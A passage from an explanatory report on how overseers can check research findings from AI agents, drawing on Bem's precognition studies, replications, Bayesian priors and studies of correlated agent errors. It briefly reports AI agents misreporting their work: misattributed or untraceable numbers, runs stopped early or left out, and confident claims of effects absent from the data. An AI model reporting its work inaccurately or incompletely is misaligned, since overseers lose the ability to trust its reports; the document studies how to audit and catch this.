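To trace each number, the overseer asks for its run identifier, dataset, metric and averaging method. Ideally, a program copies the numbers into the report from the result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this would have prevented most of the misattribution they found. For the main results, the overseer should also recalculate the score from the model's raw answers, because a correctly copied number can come from a faulty scoring script.

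Tracing only the headline figures would be a mistake. The judge in that benchmark checked two or three points about numbers in each paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on them. Yet the tracing program could verify only 14% of all the numbers in Opus's papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reported its main results correctly but was less careful with the rest, though they have not confirmed this.

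When there are too many runs to read, a program can still count them all. The overseer, or an audit agent, reads every run behind a main result, every run that touched the test data and every run that the agent stopped early or left out. The overseer then draws a random sample of the remaining runs after the agent has submitted its report, so that the agent cannot know which of them somebody will read. If 5% of those runs have a problem, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the sample has to be 299 for the same chance. Sampling is good at finding widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single decisive omission, so the program has to count every run.

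The overseer should also test the auditor, for example by planting 20 errors in a copy of the report, including missing runs and numbers from the wrong run, and counting how many the auditor finds. If it finds 12, it could easily have missed several errors of the same kind in the real report, even if it found none there.

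## Repeat the experiment with new data and independent investigators

An agent can log every run, report all of them accurately and still be wrong, because its data may contain a chance pattern or its experiment may have a flaw. Researchers often discover such errors through replication, which means repeating a study with new data. A replication is most informative when the people who run it don't share the first team's hopes, habits or equipment. Both believers and sceptics have repeated Bem's experiments, so his case shows how much a replication depends on who runs it and how.

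### The first attempts to repeat Bem's results

In *Failing the Future*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) repeated Bem's Experiment 9, in which students seemed to recall more of the words they would practise later. It had the largest effect of Bem's nine experiments (*d* = 0.42), and he had said it should be among the easiest to replicate. Each researcher ran it at a different British university with 50 participants, the same number as Bem. They preregistered the studies, used Bem's software and replaced a few American words such as "pantyhose".

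The replications also fixed a flaw in Bem's experiment. When his participants misspelt a word, the person correcting it could see whether it was a practice word. Bem said the corrections had made very little difference. In the replications, the people correcting the spelling could not see which words were practice words.

None of the three replications was significant, and the combined one-tailed p-value was 0.83. With 150 participants, the replications had a better than 99.9% chance of detecting an effect as large as Bem's, but only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, the average Bem later reported across 90 experiments. The result therefore counts heavily against his original estimate but provides little evidence about a much smaller effect.

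When the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published Bem's paper, its editors wrote that they hoped and expected others would try to replicate it. But the journal at first refused to consider a replication, and Ritchie and colleagues published theirs in *PLOS ONE*. Science-Based Medicine's *The Power of Replication* notes that the journal later "relented" and published a larger set of replications by Galak, LeBoeuf, Nelson and Simmons. Nelson and Simmons had also co-written *False-Positive Psychology*.

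Galak and colleagues repeated Experiments 8 and 9 seven times with 3,289 participants in total. Six replications found nothing and one was slightly significant, but together they gave no evidence of precognition. Even when there is no effect, at least one of seven experiments will be significant about 30% of the time.

In *The Future Failed*, Muhmenthaler, Dubravac and Meier (2022) repeated two priming experiments and a recall experiment with more than 2,000 participants and also found no evidence of precognition. The team ran each experiment in its ordinary order as well, with the cause before the response. This control is useful because a team that can't find the ordinary effect has little reason to trust its failure to find the reversed one.

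### Ninety experiments and a Bayes factor in the billions

Bem's case rests mainly on the 2014 meta-analysis of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. In the 2016 version, by Bem and five co-authors, the experiments had 12,406 participants in 14 countries. The average effect was 0.09 on a scale close to *d*, and the Bayes factor was 5.1 billion in favour of precognition.

The 90 experiments included ten of Bem's own and 11 that were not designed as replications of his. Without these 21, the average effect fell to 0.06 and the Bayes factor to 3,853, less than a millionth of the original figure. The Bayes factor was still far above 100, the paper's threshold for decisive evidence. The table sorts the remaining 69 replications in three ways.

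| Group of replications | Experiments | Participants | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 31 | 2,106 | 0.08 |
| Modified | 38 | 7,976 | 0.05 |
| Before Bem's 2011 paper | 30 | 2,193 | 0.09 |
| After it | 39 | 7,889 | 0.05 |
| Peer reviewed | 35 | 7,477 | 0.06 |
| Not peer reviewed | 34 | 2,605 | 0.06 |

Critics had several reasons to doubt the total. More than half of the replications changed Bem's procedure, which gave the experimenters new choices to make. The authors acknowledged that they could not limit the analysis to preregistered studies, and preregistered psi experiments succeed much less often than others. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers can also make biased choices in a meta-analysis, such as which studies to include.

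Many of the experiments were also small. The exact replications had an average of 68 participants, which gives less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Small experiments are particularly vulnerable to publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Suppose an effect does not exist and many teams each test 70 people, without falsifying data or p-hacking. If the teams shelve every experiment in which people score below chance, the remaining experiments will show an average effect of about 0.10. If they shelve only half of those experiments, the average will be about 0.03.

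### The authors' defence

Bem and his co-authors had searched for unpublished work by writing to researchers who had asked for his materials or shown interest in replicating the experiments. They pointed out that peer-reviewed replications had the same average effect as the others. They also calculated that it would take 544 missing experiments with almost no effect to bring the overall average down to 0.01. This calculation applies only if the missing results average just above zero. Fewer would be enough if people mostly shelve experiments that came out below chance.

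The authors ran other tests for missing or manipulated results and concluded that eight of the nine supported their findings. One method estimated that only eight experiments were missing and reduced the average effect from 0.09 to 0.07. The ninth test, which uses the relationship between an experiment's precision and its effect, reduced the average to 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

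One of the eight supporting tests, which covered the 17 individually significant experiments, was less favourable than that count implies. Very low p-values were more common among these experiments than values just below 0.05, as expected if the effect is real. This is evidence against ordinary p-hacking. But a stricter version of the test, meant to detect researchers who keep p-hacking until they reach an even lower p-value, was inconclusive.

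Bem and his co-authors also argued that an exact replication offers many of the same safeguards as preregistration, because Bem's software and instructions fix the procedure and analysis in advance. The software does limit what an experimenter can change during a session, but it doesn't stop anyone from ending the study early or not reporting it.

To explain the failures with recall, the authors divided the experiments into "fast-thinking" tasks, such as choosing a curtain, and "slow-thinking" tasks, such as remembering words. The fast tasks had an average effect of 0.11, while the slow ones had a nonsignificant 0.03. They suggested that conscious strategies interfere with psi. They also noted that 87% of the sessions in Galak and colleagues' replications took place online, without supervision. Both explanations are possible, but the authors divided the tasks into fast and slow after seeing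 the results. The division also fits poorly with Bem's earlier results, in which a recall task produced the largest effect.

### The Transparent Psi Project

The two sides needed an experiment whose result both would have to take seriously. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, describe the most thorough attempt so far, the Transparent Psi Project. They chose Bem's Experiment 1, the one with the curtains and erotic pictures, because that type of experiment had the largest average effect in the meta-analysis (0.14).

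A panel of 29 researchers reviewed the design before the study began. Fifteen thought Bem's original results showed extrasensory perception and 14 did not. Bem himself took part. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the method was of high quality and secure against questionable research practices. The process took about nine months. The panel also approved a written conclusion for every possible outcome, so nobody could reinterpret the result once it was known.

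The project had separate safeguards against different kinds of error and fraud:

- **Mistakes by experimenters.** Experimenters followed a manual and checklist. Before testing anyone, each of them had to submit a video of a practice session that met the project leaders' standards.
- **Changes to the software.** The experiment ran on a central server, and an outside auditor could compare its code with a stored copy.
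- **Changes to the data.** The server sent results straight to a public website that keeps every earlier version of a file, so anyone could follow the data as they arrived.
- **Selective exclusion.** The analysis included every erotic trial completed before the stopping point, even if the participant later quit.
- **Hidden pilots.** The team tested the procedure on 184 people, published the notes and kept those data out of the main analysis.

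Two further auditors checked the training videos and the data.

The team fixed five points at which it could analyse the results, the first after 37,836 erotic trials and the last after 136,080. At each point, it would run four tests, consisting of a confidence interval for the hit rate and three Bayes factors with different assumptions about the size of a psi effect. Each Bayes factor had to exceed 25 for or against psi, and the team could stop early only if all four tests supported the same conclusion. In simulations, this plan led to the right conclusion more than 95% of the time if the true hit rate was either 50% or at least 51%. If there was no effect, it would wrongly support precognition less than once in 5,000 studies.

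Ten laboratories in nine countries collected data between January 2020 and April 2022, and the main analysis included 2,115 participants. All four tests supported the absence of an effect at the first stopping point. Participants had guessed correctly 49.89% of the time (99.75% confidence interval, 49.11% to 50.67%), which is about 42 fewer hits than an even split. At Bem's rate of 53.07%, they would have scored about 1,160 hits above it.

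Kekecs and colleagues concluded that known biases probably produced the earlier positive results from this type of experiment. They did not claim to have disproved psi. If people could guess correctly 50.2% of the time, more than half of studies with this design would have wrongly supported the conclusion that there was no effect.

The safeguards were not perfect either. The server overwrote its access log every few days, so nobody could confirm who had logged in. The auditor still thought undetected tampering was very unlikely, because other records of the code and data existed.

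### How proponents replied

Some parapsychologists proposed that gifted people and people with "negative psi" had cancelled each other out. If so, people who scored well on their odd-numbered trials should also have scored well on their even-numbered ones. The correlation between the two scores was 0.026, indistinguishable from zero. However, each person had only 18 erotic trials, so the experiment was a weak test of individual differences.

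Another possible objection is that sceptical experimenters suppress psi, which is how some parapsychologists explained the results of Wiseman and Schlitz's staring experiments. Most of the laboratory leaders were sceptics, but Patrizio Tressoldi, a co-author of Bem's meta-analysis, led the Padua laboratory, which tested 291 of the participants. Across the project, experimenters' beliefs had no detectable relationship with the scores.

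Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* describes two other replies. Tressoldi argued that researchers should test specially selected people in states of consciousness thought to favour psi. Dean Radin, another parapsychologist, argued that obsessively strict preregistration and recording are poorly suited to psi, because they rest on the assumption that observing something doesn't change it. Rabeyron, who also worked on the meta-analysis, has questioned how well the scientific method suits psi research.

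Tressoldi's proposal is testable, but it can't be used to defend Bem's original finding, which he reported in ordinary students. Radin's reply has a more serious problem. If careful recording makes psi disappear, a careful experiment can never count against psi, and the only positive evidence will come from experiments in which error is hardest to rule out.

Gelman had declined to join the project because he thought that preregistration could not make up for small effects and poor measurements, and that a 5% chance of a false positive would only add to the confusion. The final design largely addressed the concern about false positives by using much stricter criteria. His concern about small effects and poor measurements still applies to any psi effect too small for the study to detect.

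### Why one successful replication may not be enough

Walleczek and colleagues, including Kekecs, later ran the same experiment online in three studies with 26,483 participants. In the first study, the hit rate on the erotic trials was 49.48%, slightly below chance. Nobody had predicted this, so the researchers preregistered a second study of 127,000 trials to test it. The hit rate was again below chance, at 49.65% (p = 0.013).

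A reader who stopped at the second study would have seen an unexpected pattern successfully replicated in a preregistered test on new data. But the third study, with 217,800 trials, had a hit rate of 50.07% (p = 0.50). Pooling the two preregistered studies gives a hit rate of 49.9%, about one standard error below 50%. Walleczek and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the second study's result is a false positive or some other flaw in the method.

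Agents can run hundreds of replications, and a few will succeed by chance, so an overseer should ask how many they ran and look at all of them.

### When the second researcher is a copy of the first

The researchers who tested Bem's claims had different training, worked in different places and often disliked each other's conclusions. If an overseer starts 100 sessions of the same AI model to analyze a result, all of them have the same training. If the model tends to make a mistake, many of the sessions will make it.

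A standard formula shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose *n* agents each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and *r* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Averaging their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation (*r*) of 0.2, 100 agents are equivalent to 4.8 independent researchers. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, or 5. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million copies are equivalent to no more than two independent researchers. The actual correlation will vary with the model and the question.

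*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, March 2026) illustrates these shared habits. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One hundred agents ran Sonnet 4.6 and 50 ran Opus 4.6, both since superseded. Each agent worked alone on six questions about how the market had changed. The isolation was necessary because agents could read each other's files in a trial run without it.

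All 150 agents found that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed, but they disagreed about how daily trading volume had changed. Ninety measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5% a year. Both answers are right, because the price of a share in the fund had roughly doubled. The disagreement showed that the question was ambiguous, which an overseer running a single agent would not have learned.

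The agents' agreement was less informative. To judge whether prices had become less predictable, all 50 Opus agents chose a measure called the variance ratio, while 87 of the 100 Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation. An overseer who used only Opus might have mistaken one model's tendency for a consensus among researchers.

Every agent, whichever of the two models it used, also estimated trends by fitting a line through time. In an earlier study of 164 human teams, which used different market data, 58% of the teams instead calculated relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a line, but that would be another influence they all shared.

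### Agreement by imitation

Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of giving the agents feedback. First, two AI reviewers scored and commented on every report, and the agents revised their work. Next, each agent read the five highest-scoring reports and could revise again. The table shows the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points a year.

| Question | Working alone | After AI review | After reading top reports |
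|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread (what traders earn from that gap) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

After reading the reviews, 44% of the agents changed their estimate by more than half a percentage point. But each agent received different criticisms, and roughly as many moved away from the middle of the estimates as towards it.

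The top reports had a much larger effect. For price impact, four of the five used the same type of measure, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%. For trading volume, two reports measured in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The spread of estimates stayed the same even though 91% of the agents had changed their measure.

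Copying made the disagreement about market efficiency worse. Many agents adopted the variance ratio from the top reports but calculated it in two ways. One version showed growth of about 5.5% a year, and the other showed almost no change.

An agent that copies a method and applies it to the same data will get nearly the same number whether the method is good or bad. Its agreement therefore can't confirm the result as a replication can, because a replication might have found something else. AI reviewers also chose the top reports, so if they preferred a particular measure, the agents may have converged on it for that reason. Gao and Xiao did not test for this, but they concluded that the final estimates were more alike without being more correct.

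An overseer who wants several opinions should collect them before the agents see each other's work. Later discussion may help find mistakes, but a vote taken afterwards is worth much less.

### Agents that read a biased literature

Even agents that never communicate may have read the same papers. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that research agents inherit the bias of the published record, in which failures are scarce. In one example, an agent has to propose ways to improve self-control. Many older papers support "ego depletion", the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it, but a large preregistered replication in 2016 found little evidence of the effect. An agent that retrieves only the older papers could, without making anything up, propose a well-referenced study of an effect that probably doesn't exist.

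Chauhan measures the problem as the share of published claims that papers present as successful, minus the share that hold up. In psychology, he puts these at about 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. This figure is rough because the 36% comes from one project that repeated 100 studies, and a failed replication does not prove the original claim false. Chauhan also estimates that AI systems could roughly double the distortion as they search, summarise and evaluate papers, but he based this estimate on values he chose as plausible rather than on measurements of a working system.

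Bem's first experiment shows how the bias could affect an agent. An agent that read the 2016 meta-analysis would find 14 experiments of that type, 11 with a positive effect. Only if it also found the Transparent Psi Project would it learn that a study with more than twice as many participants as all 14 combined had found no effect. Negative results also attract less attention. The Skeptic's article *The Transparent Psi Project* asked where the headlines were, given that journalists around the world had reported Bem's original findings.

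The distortion can grow if agents cite one another. Suppose one agent publishes a false claim, a second cites it as background, and a third counts both papers as support. Chauhan calls this "replication laundering" because it looks like repeated confirmation although nobody has run a new experiment. An overseer can guard against it by tracing each supporting paper to its data and counting datasets instead of papers. Agents should also search for failed replications and retractions.

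### Four steps, from rerunning the code to a sceptic's test

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a language model more honest. The overseer can test the claim in four increasingly demanding steps and stop as soon as one fails.

The easiest step is to rerun the code on the same data. This reproduction reveals missing files, unrecorded settings and reported numbers that the code doesn't produce. It can't reveal p-hacking or a flawed design, so the Beatles result would pass.

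The next step is to have a different model reanalyse the data, preferably one from another company. It should receive the question and the raw data but not the first agent's code, report or conclusion. If the two results differ, the overseer can look for the choice that caused the difference, which may come from an ambiguity in the question. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on one model's habits. It may still be a false positive, because both models analysed the same data, which may show an effect by chance, and the models may share habits learned from the same literature.

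Collecting new data helps show whether the original result was luck. Here the agent, or preferably another one, would train new pairs of models and test them on new questions, following a plan the overseer froze beforehand. The sample should usually be larger than the original, because findings selected for being significant tend to overstate the effect. The earlier plan used ten pairs of models to detect a gain of 2 percentage points, but detecting a gain of 1 point equally often would take about 34 pairs. Collecting new data won't reveal a flaw that the replication repeats, such as a judge model's preference for longer answers.

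The hardest step is to let a sceptic design the test. The sceptic should be a person or team with a real reason to doubt the claim, since an agent told to act sceptical still has the same training as the agent that made the claim. The sceptic might replace the judge model with human raters, make the answers equally long, or use situations in which lying would benefit the model. Before anyone sees the results, those who believe the claim should agree that the test is fair and say what result would change their minds. Otherwise they can object to the method afterwards, as Bem did when Wagenmakers and colleagues used milder pictures in an earlier preregistered replication.

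A sceptic can also design a test that is too weak to find anything. The overseer can check for this by including a model with a known improvement in honesty, much as Muhmenthaler and colleagues included the ordinary versions of Bem's experiments. Even a sensitive test can miss a very small effect, and it covers only the conditions the two sides chose. A failed replication also doesn't explain the original result. Kekecs and colleagues showed that Bem's effect did not return under strict conditions, but they could not tell from their data which of his choices had produced it.

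## Decide how far a significant result should change your mind

After a finding passes the earlier checks, an overseer still has to decide how likely it is to be true. The p-value alone isn't enough, because the answer also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, how often the research process detects real effects, and how often it reports effects that don't exist.

### The share of significant results that are true

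Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The prior, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it, is 10%. With 90% power, 90 of the true hypotheses give significant results. With a false-positive rate of 5%, so do 45 of the 900 false ones. That makes 135 significant results, of which 90, or 67%, are true. In general,

share true = prior × power / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

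If the false-positive rate rises to 54%, as in Claude Opus 5.5's placebo runs, the false hypotheses produce 486 significant results instead of 45, and only 16% of significant results are true. The table gives this percentage for other priors, with power still at 90%.

| Prior | True findings, 5% false-positive rate | True findings, 54% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 10% | 67% | 16% |
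| 30% | 89% | 42% |
| 50% | 95% | 63% |

How much a significant result should raise your confidence in a hypothesis depends on the test's power divided by its false-positive rate. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a true hypothesis is 18 times as likely as a false one to give a significant result. With a 54% false-positive rate, it is only 1.7 times as likely. If power and the false-positive rate were equal, a significant result would not change the probability that the hypothesis is true.

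Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that generative AI pushes science towards that point, because it makes convincing results easy to produce whether or not they are true. One of their examples is software that uses a brain scan to reconstruct what a person is looking at. An image generator tends to produce a few typical kinds of picture even when the brain data contribute almost nothing, so a sharp, plausible picture is weaker evidence than the number of pictures the software could have drawn would suggest.

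In their illustrative figures, an observer thinks a match would happen by chance once in a million attempts. But the generator has only about 50 distinct outputs, so the true chance is one in 50, and it rises to 33% if a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and shows only the best. The observer thinks a match is 900,000 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't, when the true figure is 2.7. Neither a sharper picture nor a second AI model judging the picture without new information would change the 2.7. The remedy is a placebo run of the whole process.

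### What the prior might be

The prior is harder to measure. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how scientists rated hypotheses that language models had proposed for the puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. The researchers sent invitations for 121,640 preprints and received usable ratings from 5,259 scientists, who scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on qualities including its probability of being true. These scores are opinions, and a 6 out of 9 doesn't translate into a probability, so the study can't supply a prior.

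The study gives a reason not to ask an AI model for a prior probability. When language models rated the hypotheses, they put nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35.

The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper's authors had proposed this, no model did. An agent that always proposes an effect will usually be wrong in a field where most of the effects people look for don't exist. But the human authors proposed an absence in only 0.8% of papers, so this habit alone wouldn't make agents' hypotheses much worse than people's.

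The published record is also a poor guide. Chauhan's rough estimate that 36% of psychology claims hold up is probably too high for a new hypothesis, because most of those claims had already passed a significance test before anyone tried to replicate them.

A better source is the agent's own record on similar questions. Suppose 100 of its earlier hypotheses went through held-out tests with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and 10 passed. About 6 of the 100 were probably true, since 90% of 6 plus 5% of 94 is roughly 10. This estimate is imprecise, but it is based on tests rather than impressions.

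The agent's stated confidence cannot replace this calculation. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined cases in which agents answered a research question with a confident "yes" although the data contained no effect. Most of these agents had misunderstood statistical significance, or had tried several models and believed the one with the most significant result. One agent gave a score of 80 out of 100 to the claim that having children makes extramarital affairs less likely.

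### The dispute over Bem's odds

For a single claim, the calculation is easier with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Bem and his co-authors give the example of a mild sceptic who thinks psi has a 20% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4. Data with a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of psi would raise those odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance.

In their 2011 critique, Wagenmakers and colleagues started much lower, setting the probability of precognition at 10^−20, which is odds of a hundred billion billion to one against. They said this number was an illustration, not a measurement of their beliefs. A flawless experiment with a Bayes factor of 19 would raise it only to 1.9 × 10^−19.

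The two sides also disagreed about the Bayes factor. In their reply, Bem and colleagues calculated a combined factor of 13,669 in favour of psi from his nine experiments. The same calculation with their critics' assumptions gave 0.63, slightly against psi. The critics assumed that if psi existed, there was a 57% chance that its effect size would be 0.8 or more. An effect of about 0.2 then counts against psi because it is much smaller than expected. Bem's side assumed a 90% chance that the effect would be below 0.5, which is more realistic for a psychology experiment.

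However, they got the combined figure by multiplying the nine separate factors. *A Skeptical Eye on Psi* (Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2016) calls this a serious error. Each experiment gives evidence about the effect's size, so the assumptions for the next one should change.

In 2014 Bem's team started from the critics' prior odds of 10^20 to one against psi. They rounded their meta-analysis's Bayes factor to 10^9 and concluded that it should reduce those odds to 10^11 to one. Alexander criticised both sides in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control*. If Bem were right, he argued, a second set of experiments just as strong would reduce the odds to 100 to one against, and a third would make them ten million to one in favour. But everyone could predict that more experiments of this kind would succeed, and a reasonable person who can predict results changes their mind before seeing them. At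 some point they conclude that experiments of this quality produce positive results whether or not psi exists.

Alexander thought Wagenmakers was overconfident. A person with a prior of 10^−20 would have to attribute the results to coincidence even if all 90 experiments and the meta-analysis were guaranteed to be free of flaws and bias. Alexander did not think anyone could be that certain. His criticism of the number is fair, though Wagenmakers and colleagues had chosen it only to illustrate the arithmetic.

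### Add an artefact to the calculation

Both calculations allow only two explanations, psi and chance. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of a 2003 textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, shows the effect of adding a third. Gloria Stewart had reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance predicts about 7,420. If telepathy and chance were the only possible explanations, this result would make the probability of telepathy 0.999..., with more than 100 nines after the decimal point.

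Jaynes did not believe the subject was telepathic. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, left out her bad days or invented the data, or she might have used a hidden mirror. He called all of these "deception", even honest mistakes, and thought each more likely than telepathy. A higher reported score should make a reader believe more strongly in deception. Borsboom and colleagues note a current consensus that Samuel Soal, the researcher behind these experiments, committed fraud.

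The same reasoning applies to an artefact. Suppose an overseer gives a surprising effect a prior of one in a million and an artefact in the experiment a prior of one in a hundred, and either would make the data a billion times more probable than chance would. The overseer gets each explanation's final probability by multiplying its prior by the probability of the data if that explanation is true, then dividing by the sum of these products for all the explanations, including chance.

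| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the data, relative to chance | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.00001% |
| Real effect | 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Artefact | 0.01 | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 99.99% |

Without the artefact row, the real effect would have a probability of 99.9%. The data have almost ruled out chance, but the artefact started out 10,000 times as likely as the real effect and still is. If the agent repeats the experiment and gets equally strong data, both products grow by another factor of a billion and their ratio stays the same. No amount of data from this design can change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same data.

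Bem had made a similar point. He kept his statistics simple in 2011 because he thought a reader with a low prior for psi might reasonably suspect that an unfamiliar analysis hid "some unknown flaw or artifact".

Experiments with different designs can change the ratio. Suppose three teams use different equipment, measures and procedures, each has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of an artefact, and all three get equally strong results. The chance that all three experiments are flawed is one in a million, the same as the prior for the real effect, so the two explanations are equally likely. A fourth such result would raise the probability of a real effect to 99%. But if all four teams use the same faulty judge model, they share one artefact and the ratio goes back to 10,000 to one.

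### Look for a test that separates the explanations

The overseer should therefore ask how the results would differ if the effect were real rather than an artefact. Suppose a real effect would pass a new test 90% of the time and an artefact 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of a real effect over an artefact by 18. If the two were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability of a real effect to about 95%. If an artefact was 10,000 times as likely, it is still about 556 times as likely after the pass.

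The online replications of Bem's first experiment included two controls of this kind. In one, Walleczek and colleagues replaced the participants with a random number generator. The generator should also score above chance if the software or the analysis favours hits, but not if the effect comes from human precognition.

In the other, people guessed as usual, but on some trials they saw only a grey background even if they guessed correctly. Those trials would give someone who could sense future erotic pictures nothing to sense, but a flaw that matched people's guessing habits to the computer's choices would still produce extra hits. The generator could not reveal that flaw because it has no human habits.

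### Adversarial experiments

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) proposed that an agent reporting a finding should also have to suggest other explanations for it and run the checks most likely to disprove it. Researchers have always known they should do this, but it took time they could have spent writing the next paper. Now that an agent can attempt a refutation about as easily as it can produce a finding, there is less excuse for leaving it out.

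Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents can support either side. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. The first found that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with 0.045 fewer points on a 27-point depression scale (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no relationship (p = 0.855).

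The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's confidence interval, which runs from 0.05 points fewer to 0.06 points more, includes the first agent's estimate. The prompts also told each agent which kind of analysis to prefer. The more serious problem is that neither analysis could show what causes the link, if there is one. Vitamin D might improve people's mood, or depressed people might go outside less and get less sun. Only an experiment that randomly gave people vitamin D or a placebo could distinguish these explanations, because the survey would look the same either way.

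Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments as well as reanalyse old data. They cite POPPER, a system that plans a series of attempts to refute a hypothesis and combines the results while controlling false positives. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates in much less time. It has worked only with existing databases so far, which means it can't run the vitamin D experiment.

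In machine learning, an agent can often run the experiment. Suppose a judge model marks 60% of a language model's answers as honest before a new training method and 66% after it. The new answers also sound more confident, which the judge may reward. The agent has another model rewrite each set of answers in the other set's style, without changing what they claim. The table shows the two sets of predictions.

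| Answers | If the method improves honesty | If the judge rewards confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, own style | 60% | 60% |
| Old model, confident style | 60% | 66% |
| New model, plain style | 66% | 60% |
| New model, own style | 66% | 66% |

The original experiment measured only the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same results, so the agent needs to measure the middle two. With 2,000 questions, luck would typically move the difference between two rows by about 1.5 points, so the predictions are far enough apart to distinguish. Results between the two predictions would mean that both explanations are partly right.

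The rewriting could introduce its own artefact, for example by removing a false claim along with the confident tone. The agent should therefore also paraphrase the answers that keep their own style, so that all four sets go through the same process. Someone should then check a sample of the rewritten answers against the originals.

One weakness of the proposal is that the agent picks the explanations it will test. It could pick ones that are easy to rule out, and Bao and colleagues' results suggest that language models are lenient critics. Telling the agent to be harsh isn't a good solution, because a harsh request made a model reject a real effect in Balani and Panda's experiment. It is better to have a different model or a person choose the rival explanation, and to have the agent write down both sets of predictions before running anything. Fa and Culjak do not test whether their standard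 would catch more false findings.

### Low priors and true surprises

The main objection to this way of reasoning is that a reviewer can use it to reject any result. Bem and colleagues pointed out that a sceptic who gives psi a probability of zero will never change their mind, whatever the data. A less blatant sceptic can pick a probability so low that no realistic experiment could overcome it. Suspecting an artefact can have the same effect, because a reviewer can always say there must be a flaw somewhere.

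History supports the objection. Jaynes recalls that educated people in the 18th century dismissed meteorites as folklore because their understanding of mechanics made it seem absurd that stones could fall from the sky. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study. When Jaynes and a colleague reported a way of analysing signals that was orders of magnitude more precise than the usual one, other researchers also thought at first that it was too good to be true. Jaynes and his colleague gave away their software so that doubters could try it on their own data, and the method caught on.

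In both cases the sceptics were wrong, but they could say what would change their minds, and they did change them. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* asks whether a reader who doubts extrasensory perception would need more evidence to abandon that doubt than to keep it. A reader with a low prior would, and that is reasonable if the extra amount is finite. It is less reasonable to look for artefacts only in surprising results, because an unsurprising false claim can have the same flaws and nobody will look for them.

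Borsboom and colleagues cite Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give any claim a probability of zero. They also list what would begin to persuade them that psi exists: public preregistration with every result reported, the involvement of qualified sceptics, Bayes factors instead of p-values, single large, careful experiments instead of meta-analyses, and a practical use, such as making money at a casino. A claim about AI could meet a version of each of these conditions.

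A reviewer who can't put a number on a prior can work backwards from imaginary results, a method Jaynes took from the statistician I. J. Good. The reviewer supposes that chance and the claimed effect are the only possible explanations, and asks what data would leave them undecided between the two. Jaynes put the odds of extrasensory perception at 10^−10. If people guess a card correctly one time in five by chance, he would have been undecided after about 14 correct guesses in a row.

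For the honesty claim, a reviewer might start with a 10% chance that the method works, a 30% chance that the judge rewards style, and a 60% chance that there is nothing to find. Suppose a significant result would appear 90% of the time in either of the first two cases and 5% of the time in the third. After the original significant result, the chance that the method works rises to 23%, and the chance that the judge rewards style rises to 69%.

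Before the agent runs the rewriting test, the reviewer can calculate how far each outcome should change the estimate. If a real improvement would pass 90% of the time and anything else 5% of the time, a pass would raise the 23% to 84%, and a failure would lower it to 3%. A second pass, on new questions with human raters, would raise the 84% to 99%. The reviewer writes down these figures, the tests and the score that counts as a pass. A reviewer who later wants to blame a different artefact has to name it and propose a test for it.

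Under these rules, enough successful tests can outweigh even an extremely low prior. If each test is 18 times as likely to succeed when the effect is real as when it isn't, six independent successes would raise a claim's probability from one in a million to above 90%. Starting from the 10^−20 that Wagenmakers and colleagues used as an illustration, it would take 17. The tests have to be independent because a single flaw that affected all 17 could explain every success.

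## Apply the checks to automated alignment research

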